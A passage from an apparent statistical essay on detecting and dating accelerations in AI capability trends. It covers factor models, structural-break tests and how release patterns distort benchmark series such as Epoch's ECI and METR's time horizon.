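When the baseline is that short, an error in its fitted slope looks like a slope change. Suppose an analyst fits a line to evenly spaced releases, extends it over the next five, and calculates the triangular U for those five. If there were no break and the line were known exactly, U would fall outside ±3 only 0.3% of the time. With a fitted line, this happens 17% of the time for a baseline of ten releases, 10% for 13 and 2% for 30. The analyst therefore has to fit the trend in each simulated record too, which makes the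 threshold much higher. With 13 baseline releases, the standard deviation of U is 1.85 instead of 1, so a slope change has to be 1.85 times as large to stand out equally well.

Pooling reduces this error less when the residuals are positively correlated across series. If two series share their release dates and have a residual correlation of 0.6, the errors in their fitted slopes also have a correlation of 0.6. When one trend line is too flat, the others are likely to be too flat, and all the series will then seem to accelerate.

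## A break in a shared capability factor

When one advance in training raises scores on many benchmarks at once, their residuals move together. A factor model describes this by assuming that every series responds to the same unobserved quantity, the common factor. For AI benchmarks, the natural candidate is general capability. The value of series i at date t is

xᵢₜ = aᵢ + λᵢ·fₜ + eᵢₜ.

Here f is the factor, λ is the series' loading, a is a constant, and e is noise that affects only that series. The model becomes dynamic when a second equation describes how the factor moves over time. For a factor with a steady trend, this could be

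fₜ = fₜ₋₁ + μ + uₜ,

where μ is the average growth per period and u is a random shock. A lasting acceleration is an increase in μ, but a run of positive shocks looks the same for a while. Averaging many series removes most of e and none of u, which is why the evidence for a shared shift levels off however many correlated series an analyst adds.

### Three breaks that look alike

Suppose the factor grows by 10 units a year and four series have loadings of 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The table gives each series' yearly growth before a break and after each of three kinds of break.

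| Event | Series 1 | Series 2 | Series 3 | Series 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break yet | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| The factor's growth rises to 15 | 15 | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| Series 1's loading rises from 1 to 2 | 20 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| A new factor adds 5 a year to series 1 and 2 | 15 | 13 | 6 | 4 |

All three breaks raise the average growth rate, so a chart of the average could signal after any of them. Only a change in the factor's growth raises every series' growth rate by the same proportion, here 50%. Unlike a change in one loading, a new factor also has its own shocks, so series 1 and 2 would start to deviate together in ways that series 3 and 4 don't share.

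A proportional change in all the loadings looks the same in the data as a change in the factor's growth, because each series depends only on the product of its loading and the factor. If two series have loadings of 1 and 0.5 and the factor gains 10 in a year, the series gain 10 and 5. If they later gain 20 and 10 a year, either the factor now gains 20 a year, or it still gains 10 and the loadings have doubled to 2 and 1. *The likelihood ratio test for structural changes in factor models* (Bai, Duan and Han, 2022) shows more generally that a model with a break in its loadings is equivalent to one with constant loadings and a change in the variance of its factors.

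The size of the shocks can help show whether the loadings changed. Doubling the loadings would double the effect of u as well as the growth rate. If growth doubled but the shared fluctuations stayed the same size, a change in loadings would be a less plausible explanation, because it would require the factor's shocks to halve at the same time. Short records make it hard to tell whether the fluctuations changed. Even an analyst who could observe the factor directly, with six gains before the break and six after it, would detect a doubling of the fluctuations only about 40% of the time at the 5% level.

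For AI, loadings could change proportionally if developers began tuning their models to the format of benchmarks in general. The same gain in ability would then raise every score by more, and an analyst could not distinguish this from faster progress using the benchmarks alone.

### Tests that use estimated factors

The factor is unobserved, so analysts have to estimate it, usually with principal components. This method finds the weighted combination of series that accounts for the most variance, then the next combination that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (Boldea and Hall, 2025) reviews the tests that economists have built on these estimates.

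A break in the loadings distorts the estimates because no single set of loadings fits both periods. Principal components analysis of the whole record may then add an extra factor that is near zero before the break but not after it. Jörg Breitung and Sandra Eickmeier pointed out in 2011 that r real factors can turn into as many as 2r apparent ones, known as pseudo-factors.

Breitung and Eickmeier's test applies to one series at a time. It regresses the series on the estimated factors, with one set of loadings before the candidate date and another after it, and measures how much better this fits than a single set. A large break creates pseudo-factors, and if the regression includes them, constant loadings can fit both periods. As Boldea and Hall explain, the test can therefore lose power as the break gets larger. Unstable loadings in other series can also distort the result for a stable one.

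Liang Chen, Juan Dolado and Jesús Gonzalo (2014) used the extra factor as evidence of a break. Their test regresses the first estimated factor on the others and checks whether the coefficients change at the candidate date. Principal component analysis makes the factors uncorrelated over the whole record, so without a break the coefficients should be near zero both before and after that date. A break can make the factors correlate positively on one side of the date and negatively on the other. The test has little power to detect a proportional change in all the loadings, because such a change creates no extra factor. It also requires at least two estimated factors.

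Xu Han and Atsushi Inoue (2015) compared all the average squares and products of the estimated factors before and after the date. With two factors, these are two variances and one covariance. The test also detects proportional changes, but a positive result doesn't show whether the factor or the loadings changed.

The likelihood-ratio test of Bai and colleagues uses the same variances but takes their logarithms, which makes it more sensitive to a factor that appears from nowhere. For one estimated factor with variance v₁ over the first k dates and v₂ over the remaining T − k, the statistic is

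LR = −k·log v₁ − (T − k)·log v₂.

Suppose there are 50 dates on each side of the break. Variances of 0.5 and 1.5 give a statistic of 14. If the factor is almost absent at first, with variances of 0.01 and 1.99, the statistic is 196, although the difference between the variances has not quite doubled.

These tests check for changes in variance, but the main question about AI is whether average growth has changed. They can miss such a change because the usual first step is to subtract each series' average over the whole record. If the factor's growth doubles from 10 to 20 exactly halfway through, subtracting the average of 15 leaves −5 before the break and +5 after it. The squares are equal, so comparing average squares would miss the break. Bai and colleagues extend their test to changes in the mean. For AI data, it is simpler to estimate the factor and then test it for a change in slope,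 like any single series.

### Separating the factor from the loadings

Koo, Wong and Zhong (2024), in *Disentangling Structural Breaks in Factor Models for Macroeconomic Data*, devised a way to divide a break between the factor and the loadings. The analyst splits the record at the break date, estimates the factors separately on each side and gives them the same variance. Any change in the factors' true size then appears in the estimated loadings. The next step is to regress the new loadings on the old ones across all the series:

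new λᵢ = Z·old λᵢ + wᵢ.

Z is the part of the change that all the series share, and w is the remainder for each series. A Z-test checks whether the factors' variances and covariances changed, and a W-test checks whether the remainders differ from zero.

This assigns every proportional change to the factor by convention, so it doesn't solve the two-series problem. The convention is reasonable for a large set of economic series, because a change in one factor is more plausible than a hundred loadings changing by the same proportion at once. It is less reasonable for benchmarks, because a single change in how developers tune or test models could affect every benchmark.

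Koo and colleagues applied the method to 124 quarterly series on the US economy from 1959 to 2019. They tested two known break dates: 1984, when the economy became much less volatile, and 2008, during the financial crisis. Both kinds of change were statistically significant at both dates. Their main finding is that the total variance of the factors fell by more than 60% in 1984. In 2008 it hardly changed, although 48 to 67 of the series had breaks in their loadings, depending on the number of factors. A method that assumes constant factor variance would have attributed the 1984 fall to changed loadings. Han and Inoue's test could not have shown which had changed, because in simulations it detected every break, whether in the factors, the loadings or both.

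In *Testing common structure in high-dimensional factor models*, Düker and Pipiras (2026) test whether the loadings after a break are a linear transformation of those before it, which would make the break indistinguishable from a change in the factors. They could not reject this for the break at the end of 1983, but they rejected it for one in 1979. Their result supports a change in the factors in 1983–84, but not the additional loading breaks that Koo and colleagues found. Low power may explain the disagreement, because only about 19 quarters separate Düker and Pipiras's two breaks.

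When this method is applied to only a few series, a change in one loading can look like a change in the factor. In the four-series example, doubling only the first loading gives Z = 1.46, almost the same as the 1.5 that a true 50% increase in the factor would give. The remainders are +0.54 for the first series and −0.37, −0.28 and −0.19 for the other three. With 40 equally loaded series, doubling one loading would give a Z of only 1.025.

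The joint W-test averages the remainders over all the series, and its theory requires the loadings to average near zero. This is a further problem for AI benchmarks because nearly all of them have positive loadings on general capability. If the old loadings are all equal, the remainders always sum to zero, so the joint test would miss any change in individual loadings. Koo and colleagues also give a version for individual series that doesn't require the loadings to average near zero.

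The thresholds don't work for short records either. Even with 200 series and 200 dates, the Z-test gave false alarms in 14 to 22% of simulated records, compared with a target of 5%, before correcting for running two tests. An analyst with thirteen dates can still use the decomposition to describe a break, but would need simulated thresholds to test it.

### The ECI as a one-factor model

The ECI comes from a factor model with a single factor. Ho and colleagues write a model's expected score on a benchmark as

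score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. If capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. If α is 2 and capability exceeds difficulty by 1, it is 88%.

Converting the score s into log-odds gives the factor model in its usual form:

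log(s/(1 − s)) = αC − αD.

C is the factor, α is the benchmark's loading, and −αD is its constant. Unlike a dynamic factor model, this one has no equation for how the factor changes over time. Each AI model gets its own C, and the fit ignores release dates, so the method doesn't impose the roughly straight trend in the ECI. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI now builds the public index from 41 benchmarks.

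The ambiguity between loadings and factor appears here too, because multiplying every α by 2 and halving every C and D leaves all the expected scores unchanged. To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues set α to 1 and D to 0 for one benchmark, WinoGrande. They also give each benchmark the same α for old and new models, so if all the true loadings rose by the same proportion at some date, the fit would show faster growth in C.

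Ho and colleagues looked for signs that developers tune models to benchmarks. They estimated capabilities separately from benchmarks whose results developers publish and from other benchmarks. The first set gave scores 0.12 units higher on average, which is less than three months of progress at the frontier's rate of 0.55 units a year. The difference was not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison doesn't show whether the gap widened at a particular date.

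The S-shaped curve also prevents a false break in the loadings. At a score of s, a small gain in capability raises the raw score by α·s(1 − s) times the gain. This multiplier is 0.25α at a score of 50% but less than 0.05α at 95%. An analyst who put raw percentages into an ordinary factor model would therefore see loadings fall as scores approached 100%. The curve corrects for this, but scores near 100% still measure capability less precisely. In a simplified calculation, *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates that a score of 50% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark would determine a model's ECI to within about 0.75 points, compared with about 4 points for a score of 95%.

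One factor fits most of the data fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounts for an average of 81% of the variance. Ho and colleagues also found that C predicts METR's time horizon, with

log(time horizon) = 3.69·C − 4.58

and an R² of 0.85. The log horizon thus behaves like another series with a loading of 3.69. If general capability began to grow twice as fast, the horizon should double twice as often.

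### Looking for an acceleration in the index

Ho and colleagues simulated AI models released over a decade to measure how quickly a change would show up in the index. Capability rose at a constant rate until the start of 2027 and then two, four or eight times as fast, while benchmark difficulty kept rising at the old pace. A typical setup had 600 models and 30 benchmarks. Each model received scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and scores below 5% or above 95% didn't count.

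They then estimated capabilities from the scores alone, fitted two connected lines to the frontier models, and estimated the break date as part of the fit. They counted a detection when the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one passed a threshold.

Detecting a doubled growth rate took two to three months when noise was moderate and every model accelerated. This was 27% faster than when only a quarter of the models accelerated. The gap is probably modest because the test uses only frontier models, and the accelerating quarter would soon set most of the records. Noise mattered much more, as raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The size of the acceleration had surprisingly little effect.

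The simulation doesn't cover a break in only some skills. Even when a quarter of the models accelerated, each of those models improved on every benchmark, because the simulated scores came from a single capability number.

The method's false-positive rate is a more serious weakness. In simulated records with no acceleration, the method reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and length of the record. Suppose the method always detects a real acceleration, and an analyst initially thinks there is a 20% chance that one has occurred. A detection would raise that chance to only 40% with a 38% false-positive rate, compared with 83% if the rate were 5%. Ho and colleagues call their method "ad hoc" and recommend it for flagging possible accelerations that need other evidence.

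On real data, the same method put a break in April 2024. Frontier capability grew by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after, a 1.95-fold acceleration. This is just below the method's threshold of 2, so it doesn't count as a detection. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 reduced the ratio to 1.7 and moved the break to mid-2024.

METR had reported that the doubling time of its time horizon may have shortened from seven months to four in 2024, a similar acceleration of 1.75-fold. A one-factor model would predict similar changes in both series if general capability had accelerated. But simulated records with no break often passed a threshold higher than 1.95, and the same strong models contribute to both series, so the agreement is weaker evidence than two independent detections would be.

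### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic included a similar check in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that reports the model's safety and capability tests. It used an internal version of the ECI. A summary titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and that its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. Anthropic split the trend at an earlier model and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It tried three breakpoints:

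| Breakpoint | Earlier slope, points a year | Later slope, points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The highest ratio uses the least data, because Mythos Preview was the only frontier model after Opus 4.6. Its level therefore largely determines the later slope, and a one-off jump could produce the same ratio. According to a statement in a comment on *Over eight months of progress in two*, Anthropic put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above the trend through Opus 4.6. A jump of that size adds 35 points a year to a slope measured over two months, but only 12 to one measured over six months. The ratio alone therefore can't distinguish a level shift from a slope change.

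The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, provided inconclusive evidence. It was only about 1 point above the old trend, within its margin of error. It scored lower than Mythos Preview, so it didn't enter the frontier series or change the slope ratio. The two earlier breakpoints are more informative because they leave more models after the break. Their slope ratios, 2.00 and 1.86, are close to each other, which suggests that the ratio of 4.28 came mostly from the short interval.

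Mythos Preview's score was also uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. In a passage that andsoitis posted to a discussion forum, the system card says the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and method. It attributes the bend to particular advances that human researchers made without meaningful help from the AI models of the time. The slope ratio can't test that explanation, because a faster-growing factor looks the same whether people or AI systems made the discoveries behind it.

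### If only coding sped up

A single factor may also be too few. The main candidate for a second is the component that separates Claude models from others, which Epoch AI calls "Claudiness". Epoch compared the sizes of the components with those from random data of the same shape. Claudiness was borderline, and all the smaller components looked like noise.

The component could reflect two lasting kinds of ability, but an extra factor can also appear when loadings change over time, for example if developers began to put more effort into agentic coding. An analysis of all the models together can't easily separate these explanations. Other studies differ on how many factors there are. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one study that found three factors and another that found only one, and *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* extends the index to four skills.

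Suppose that 10 of 40 benchmarks test coding and that they all have the same α. Coding ability starts to grow by 28 points a year instead of 14, while every other ability continues at 14. If all the benchmarks have equal influence, the index will rise by

0.25·28 + 0.75·14 = 17.5 points a year.

This is a 1.25-fold acceleration, well below the threshold that Ho and colleagues used. After a year, the index is 3.5 points above its old trend. The coding benchmarks are 10.5 points above what the index predicts and the others are 3.5 points below, so the others would seem to be falling behind even though their own trends had not changed.

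But benchmarks don't have equal influence. In a least-squares fit, a benchmark's influence on a model's estimated capability is roughly proportional to the square of α·s(1 − s). One with a score of 50% therefore has about 28 times the influence of one at 95%. The result depends heavily on which benchmarks still have room for improvement:

| Typical scores | Coding's share of influence | Index growth, points a year | Acceleration |
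|---|---|---|---|
| All benchmarks at the same level | 25% | 17.5 | 1.25-fold |
| Coding at 50%, the rest at 95% | 90% | 26.6 | 1.9-fold |
| Coding at 95%, the rest at 50% | 1% | 14.2 | 1.01-fold |

So the same change in coding could look like a near-doubling of general progress or almost disappear. These figures hold the benchmarks' slopes and difficulties fixed, but refitting the index could make the coding benchmarks' curves steeper, which would absorb part of the acceleration. Epoch AI similarly warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field.

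Real scores already deviate from the one-factor model in this way. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern.

A break in coding ability alone could also make the time horizon seem to confirm a general acceleration. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, so the log horizon would grow about twice as fast, and the ECI could steepen on the same date.

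A separate index for each skill would show the difference. In the coding example, the index of the ten coding benchmarks would grow twice as fast as before, while the index of the other thirty would stay on its old trend. Epoch AI has a method for building such indices, and its *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* adapted that method to about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks.

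## Dating a break that several series share

Judging whether the ECI and the time horizon steepened on the same date requires knowing how precisely each break can be dated. An analyst with one series can only narrow the date of a level shift to a range of neighbouring observations, and a longer record doesn't shrink that range. Adding series that share the break can shrink it, in the best case to a single date.

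### One series and a long record

Suppose a series shifts up by δ, and its residuals are independent with standard deviation σ. As in the offline tests, the estimated date is the one that minimizes the sum of squared residuals. A candidate date ℓ observations from the true one puts ℓ observations on the wrong side of the break. This raises the sum by δ²ℓ on average, but noise also changes it by a random amount with standard deviation 2δσ√ℓ. When δ equals σ, the average increase and the standard deviation are equal at ℓ = 4, so noise can easily make a date four observations off look better than the true one.

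Neither quantity includes the length of the record. Observations far from the break improve the estimates of the averages before and after it, but only observations near the break help to date it. Casini and Perron similarly explain that as the record grows, an analyst can estimate the break's relative position (say, 40% of the way through) more and more precisely, but the error in the date itself doesn't shrink to zero.

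Bai (2010), in *Common breaks in means and variances for panel data*, simulated the likely error in the estimated break date. An approximate 90% interval extends 7/A observations on either side, where A is the noncentrality, here δ²/σ². The 7 becomes 11 for a 95% interval and 20 for a 99% interval. With ECI records 53 days apart, a level shift of one standard deviation has a 90% interval of about a year in each direction. A jump of 6 points, five times the usual scatter, would have an interval of less than one release. Level shifts are therefore hard to date mainly when they are modest.

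### Adding independent series

To date a shared break with Bai's estimator, the analyst fits separate averages before and after each candidate date in every series, adds up the squared residuals across the series for each date, and picks the date with the smallest total. The shifts can differ in size and direction, and some series need not shift at all.

With four independent series that each shift by one standard deviation, the average penalty for a wrong date is four times as large but the noise is only twice as large, so the two are equal at ℓ = 1 instead of ℓ = 4. The confidence interval is a quarter as wide, because its width is inversely proportional to the noncentrality. Bai, Lumsdaine and Stock (1998) found in *Testing For and Dating Common Breaks in Multivariate Time Series* that the width is inversely related to the number of series that share the break, and applied this to output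 growth in three European countries. *Bai Lumsdaine Stock REStud 1998*, a replication by the statistical software company Estima, reports that a programming error put the published break dates off by one period, an error that a confidence interval would not reveal.

Bai proved that the chance of finding the exact date approaches 100% as independent series are added, provided that the sum of the squared shifts grows quickly enough. This holds even with a short record and a single observation after the break. In a simulation of 100 series over ten dates, with shifts of up to two standard deviations, the estimator found the right date every time. For AI progress, this would mean dating a break at the latest release without waiting for the next one.

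The gain is already large with far fewer series. In another simulation, Bai used 100 dates and random shifts of at most one standard deviation:

| Series | Median length of 90% interval, in dates | How often it held the true date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 64% |
| 5 | 9 | 83% |
| 10 | 5 | 90% |
| 20 | 3 | 95% |

With one series, the confidence interval for the break date is wide, yet it contains the true date less often than its stated confidence level implies. Casini and Perron describe an alternative by Elliott and Müller with much more accurate coverage, but its intervals can be as long as the whole series.

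Bai advises against dating each series separately and averaging the results, because the estimated date for a series without a break can fall anywhere. To find out which series changed, an analyst can test each one for a break at the common date estimated from all the others. That date is effectively fixed in advance for the series being tested, so the ordinary threshold applies.

### When the series share their errors

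All of this requires residuals that are at most weakly correlated across series. In Horváth, Hušková and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation of the Time of Change in Panel Data*, each series has noise of its own, with variance s², and also responds to a common factor with loading λ. Their results imply that the width of the interval is roughly proportional to

(Σδᵢ²sᵢ² + (Σδᵢλᵢ)²) / (Σδᵢ²)².

If four series each shift by 1, with a residual variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6, then s² is 0.4 and λ² is 0.6. The numerator is 1.6 + 9.6 = 11.2 and the denominator is 16, so the interval is 70% as wide as with one series. This matches the effective number of 1.43 series. Adding more such series cannot narrow the interval below 60% of the single-series width.

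The term Σδᵢλᵢ measures how closely the shifts line up with the loadings. If two series shift up and two shift down, the term is zero and the interval shrinks to 10%. As with detection, a general acceleration is the unfavourable case, because it most strongly moves the series that share the most noise. Horváth and colleagues proved that when this term dominates, the common factor alone determines the error in the date. If only one of the four series shifts, their estimator gains nothing from the other three, but weighting the series by Σ⁻¹ would cut the interval to 51%.

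Horváth and colleagues also dated a break in the growth of output per person in 113 countries, using 51 annual figures for each. They estimated the break at 1979/80, with a 90% interval six years long. Their second example used 23 exchange rates against the dollar over 500 trading days, and the interval contained a single day in May 2002. But currencies quoted in large numbers had dominated the sum of squares. After they rescaled every currency to its starting value, the interval widened to 39 trading days. An analyst who pooled ECI points with minutes of time horizon without rescaling them would make the same mistake.

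One remedy is to estimate the common factor and remove it. Karavias, Narayan and Westerlund (2021), in *Structural Breaks in Interactive Effects Panels and the Stock Market Reaction*, did this for 61 stock markets over 38 weeks and dated a change in their response to COVID-19 to the first week of April 2020. Their estimate of the break date again becomes exact as series are added. However, the method needs explanatory variables that respond to the same factors as the outcome, and the only explanatory variable in a typical AI series is the date.

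### Changes of slope

An acceleration is a bend in a trend, and the arithmetic is different for a bend. If the two lines must meet at the break, misplacing it by a time ℓ moves the later line up or down by γℓ, where γ is the change in slope. This affects every later observation, so distant observations help to date the break after all. The penalty grows with ℓ² and the noise with ℓ, which gives a standard error of about

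2σ / (γ·√(n·q(1 − q))).

Here n is the number of evenly spaced observations and q is the fraction that come before the break. This matches the rate that Perron and Zhu (2005) derived for joined trends. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the noncentrality.

In the earlier example, where the ECI's growth doubles halfway through 13 records, the standard error of the date is about 35 days. Here is how three more series with the same release dates and equally visible breaks would help:

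| | Level shift: interval width | Slope change: standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One series | 100% | 100% (35 days) |
| Four, independent | 25% | 50% (17 days) |
| Four, correlation 0.6 | 70% | 84% (29 days) |
| Any number, correlation 0.6 | at least 60% | at least 77% (27 days) |

Kim (2011) extended Bai's estimator to trend breaks in panels with a common factor. If series with larger loadings on that factor also tend to have larger slope changes, adding series no longer speeds up the estimator's convergence. Karavias and colleagues summarise the result as showing that the factors make the least-squares estimate of the break date inconsistent.

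The formula also assumes that residuals don't accumulate. If each shock permanently moved the trend, as in the dynamic factor model, the error in the date would grow with the length of the record.

### April or October 2024?

Epoch AI dated the bend in the ECI to April 8, 2024. Like Ho and colleagues, it fitted two joined lines to the record-setting models, using the 17 from December 2021 to December 2025. The best fit rises 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 after it, which is about 1.85 times as fast and which Epoch rounds to a 90% acceleration. Epoch then resampled the data and repeated the fit to get a 90% interval for the date, which runs from March 17, 2023 to August 19, 2024, about 17 months. The formula above gives a similar width, because these older scores scatter by about 3.3 points around the fitted lines.

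Epoch found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024 but gave no interval for the date. October lies outside the interval for the ECI's break, but the horizon's date is uncertain too, so a comparison has to allow for errors in both dates before treating the breaks as separate.

*Testing for Common Breaks in a Multiple Equations System* (Oka and Perron, 2016) provides a test of whether several series break on the same date. The test fits all the series twice, once with a common break date and once with separate dates, and compares the likelihoods. Separate dates always fit at least as well, so the test rejects a common date only if the improvement exceeds a threshold found by simulation. The paper excludes joined trend lines like Epoch's, but the same comparison is still informative for them.

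Refitting the 17 ECI records reproduces Epoch's slopes. Epoch's table also includes 15 record horizons from METR, and the trend in their logarithms accelerates by 43% in early October. Moving the ECI's break to early October raises its sum of squared residuals by 18%, and moving the horizon's break to April 8 raises its sum by 21%. An ordinary F test at the 10% level would allow increases of 24% and 29%, respectively, so it doesn't clearly rule out a break in either series at the other's date. By the same test, the horizon's break could lie anywhere from about February 2024 to May 2025.

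The best common date is mid-July 2024, which raises each sum by about 7%. If the residuals are independent across the two series, the likelihood-ratio statistic is

17·log(1.07) + 15·log(1.07) ≈ 2.2.

The test statistic is below 3.84, the usual 5% critical value for one restriction, so the data don't reject a common date. Positive correlation between the two series' residuals would make the test stricter, because shared errors move both estimated dates in the same direction and partly cancel when one date is subtracted from the other. With a correlation of 0.6 and identical release dates, the variance of the gap between the dates would fall by 60%, which might be enough to reject a common date. The residuals have a correlation of about 0.7 on the five days when both series set a record, but five points are far too few to rely on.

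The October date also depends heavily on two old models. METR's record begins with GPT-2 in 2019 and davinci-002 in 2020, and the next record horizon is GPT-4's in March 2023. Without GPT-2 and davinci-002, the horizon's best break date moves to the spring of 2024, and October fits only 9% worse. If the ECI record also begins with GPT-4, its best break date moves to early 2024. Compared with that date, a break in April raises the ECI fit's sum of squared residuals by about a tenth, while a break in October more than triples it. April 2024 therefore seems a better shared date than October. But only two ECI records would then come before the break, and Epoch's confidence interval for one of them, GPT-4, runs from 115 to 133.

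Even a firm date wouldn't identify the cause. Epoch says the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, but the first of these in its data, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out on September 12, 2024, after the 90% interval for the ECI's break had ended. The difference could arise because the two fitted lines are required to meet, so a sudden jump shows up as an earlier bend. A jump of about 3 points in September, followed by growth at the new rate, would produce the same later trend as a bend in April.

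In *Dating the Integration of World Equity Markets*, Bekaert, Harvey and Lumsdaine searched for a common break in several series as countries opened their stock markets to foreigners. Their estimated dates were usually later than the official reforms. They interpret the gap as the difference between permitting foreign investment and actual market integration.

### When the true dates differ

An estimator that assumes a common break date returns one even if the series broke at different times. Bai suggests treating the result as an estimate of the average of the separate dates. This interpretation suits slope changes, where the penalty for misdating a series' break grows with the square of the distance from its true date. Two equally informative series that bend six months apart will give a common date about halfway between the two bends.

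With only a few level shifts, the result can be quite different, because each series' penalty grows in proportion to the distance from its own break. Suppose one series shifts at observation 10 with a noncentrality of 2, and another at observation 16 with a noncentrality of 1. Each step from 10 towards 16 adds about 2 to the first series' penalty and subtracts about 1 from the second's. The estimate therefore tends to stay near 10, and the second series has little influence on it.

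Forcing both series in Epoch's data to break in mid-July hardly changes the estimated accelerations, which are 1.86-fold for the ECI and 1.37-fold for the time horizon, but it hides the possible six-month lag between the breaks. If the two series were independent and equally informative, the standard error of the pooled date would be about 30% smaller than that of either series alone. But if the breaks really came in April and October, the pooled estimate would be a date when neither trend changed, despite its smaller standard error.

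## Irregular release dates and missing scores

Most AI capability series gain a point only when a developer releases a model, and testers run each model on only some benchmarks. Break tests usually require a value for every series at every date. An analyst can fill the gaps or use a method that allows missing values, and this choice can create a break, hide one or move its date.

### Ten benchmarks run on one model

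When testers run a new model on ten benchmarks, ten series gain a point at once. If the model is unusually strong for its date, all ten points tend to be high. Suppose each residual has a variance of 1, of which 0.6 comes from the model and 0.4 from the benchmark. A break then raises every score by one standard deviation, and the analyst has ten scores from after the break:

| Models since the break | Benchmarks per model | Noncentrality |
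|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 2 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

One model can contribute the equivalent of at most 1.67 independent scores, however many benchmarks it is tested on, so the number of distinct models limits the evidence. Treating the ten benchmarks as independent would raise the false-alarm rate of a one-sided test from 5% to 26%. Testing more models wouldn't lower that rate, because the assumed standard deviation would still be too small by the same proportion. An analyst who estimates uncertainty by resampling should draw models, each with all its scores, rather than individual scores.

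Even the last row of the table is optimistic, because it assumes that different models deviate independently, which is probably false for two variants of the same model.

Different models' scores also share errors because the models take much the same tests. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours, according to AIgazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 Sets New AI Task Time Horizon Record*. A commenter from METR, replying to the post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, explained that such intervals are wide largely because of uncertainty about the task suite. An unusually easy suite would raise all the horizons together, so the differences between models are more certain than their separate intervals suggest.

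### Four ways to turn releases into a series

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares four ways of preparing the same data:

- **Records:** only models that beat every earlier release, on their release dates.
- **Flagships:** the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record.
- **Carried forward:** the best score so far, repeated every day until a model beats it.
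- **Interpolated:** daily values on a straight line from each record to the next.

Epoch's main conclusions held under all four, but conclusions drawn from other data might not. In the invented example below, the best available technology improves by exactly one point a month. Developers release a record-setting model every six months in the first year and every two months after that.

| Month | Release | Score | Record | Flagship | Carried forward | Interpolated |
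|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A1 | 100 | yes | yes | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | none | | | | 100 | 103 |
| 6 | B1 | 106 | yes | yes | 106 | 106 |
| 9 | A1 Mini | 104 | no | no | 106 | 109 |
| 12 | A2 | 112 | yes | yes | 112 | 112 |
| 14 | B1.5 | 114 | yes | no | 114 | 114 |
| 15 | C1 | 113 | no | yes | 114 | 115 |
| 16 | A2.5 | 116 | yes | no | 116 | 116 |
| 18 | B2 | 118 | yes | yes | 118 | 118 |

In the first year, the carried-forward series is flat for six months at a time and falls up to 6 points behind the underlying trend. Later it never falls more than 2 points behind. Straight lines fitted to the daily values rise by 0.75 points a month in the first year and 0.89 in the last six months. This looks like a 19% acceleration, but only the frequency of releases has changed.

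Carrying scores forward also makes unrelated series seem to move together. Suppose the same record-setting models gain 6, 6, 2, 2 and 2 points on the first benchmark and 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4 on a second. Across the five releases, the gains have a correlation of −1. But the daily changes in the two carried-forward series have a correlation of about +0.8, because both series jump on the same five days and don't change on any other day.

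Interpolation recovers the steady growth of one point a month. But it can't fill the current gap until the next record arrives, so it can't help with live monitoring. It can also make a break look earlier than it was. If A2 had scored 118 in month 12 instead of 112, the interpolated value for month 9 would be 112, which is 3 points above trend three months before A2's release.

Frequent releases also inflate the best observed score. If four equally capable models come out instead of one, and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the best of the four scores will be about 1.2 points too high on average. Records and interpolated values both include this bias. Flagships are less affected because the analyst keeps disappointing models such as C1, but someone has to decide which releases count as flagships, and Epoch's list covers only three developers.

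Both daily methods turn six records into more than 500 values, and a test that treated these as separate observations would find many spurious breaks. To check how much its rankings of trend curves depended on particular data, Epoch AI dropped single releases from the release-based series and whole blocks of days from the daily ones. It also measured prediction errors per release and per day, because a per-release average gives more weight to periods with many releases. For a break test, it seems safest to use one point per release at its true date and repeat the analysis with only flagship models.

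Developers choose when to release their models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 estimated that progress had accelerated 1.7-fold, and METR's estimate of 1.9 was higher because it included unreleased models. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), argues that the public models alone could support a one-off step at Mythos with no other change in pace, but that the internal models rule this out. Whether a break looks like a level shift or a slope change can therefore depend on which models the analyst can see.

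### A Kalman filter with a score missing

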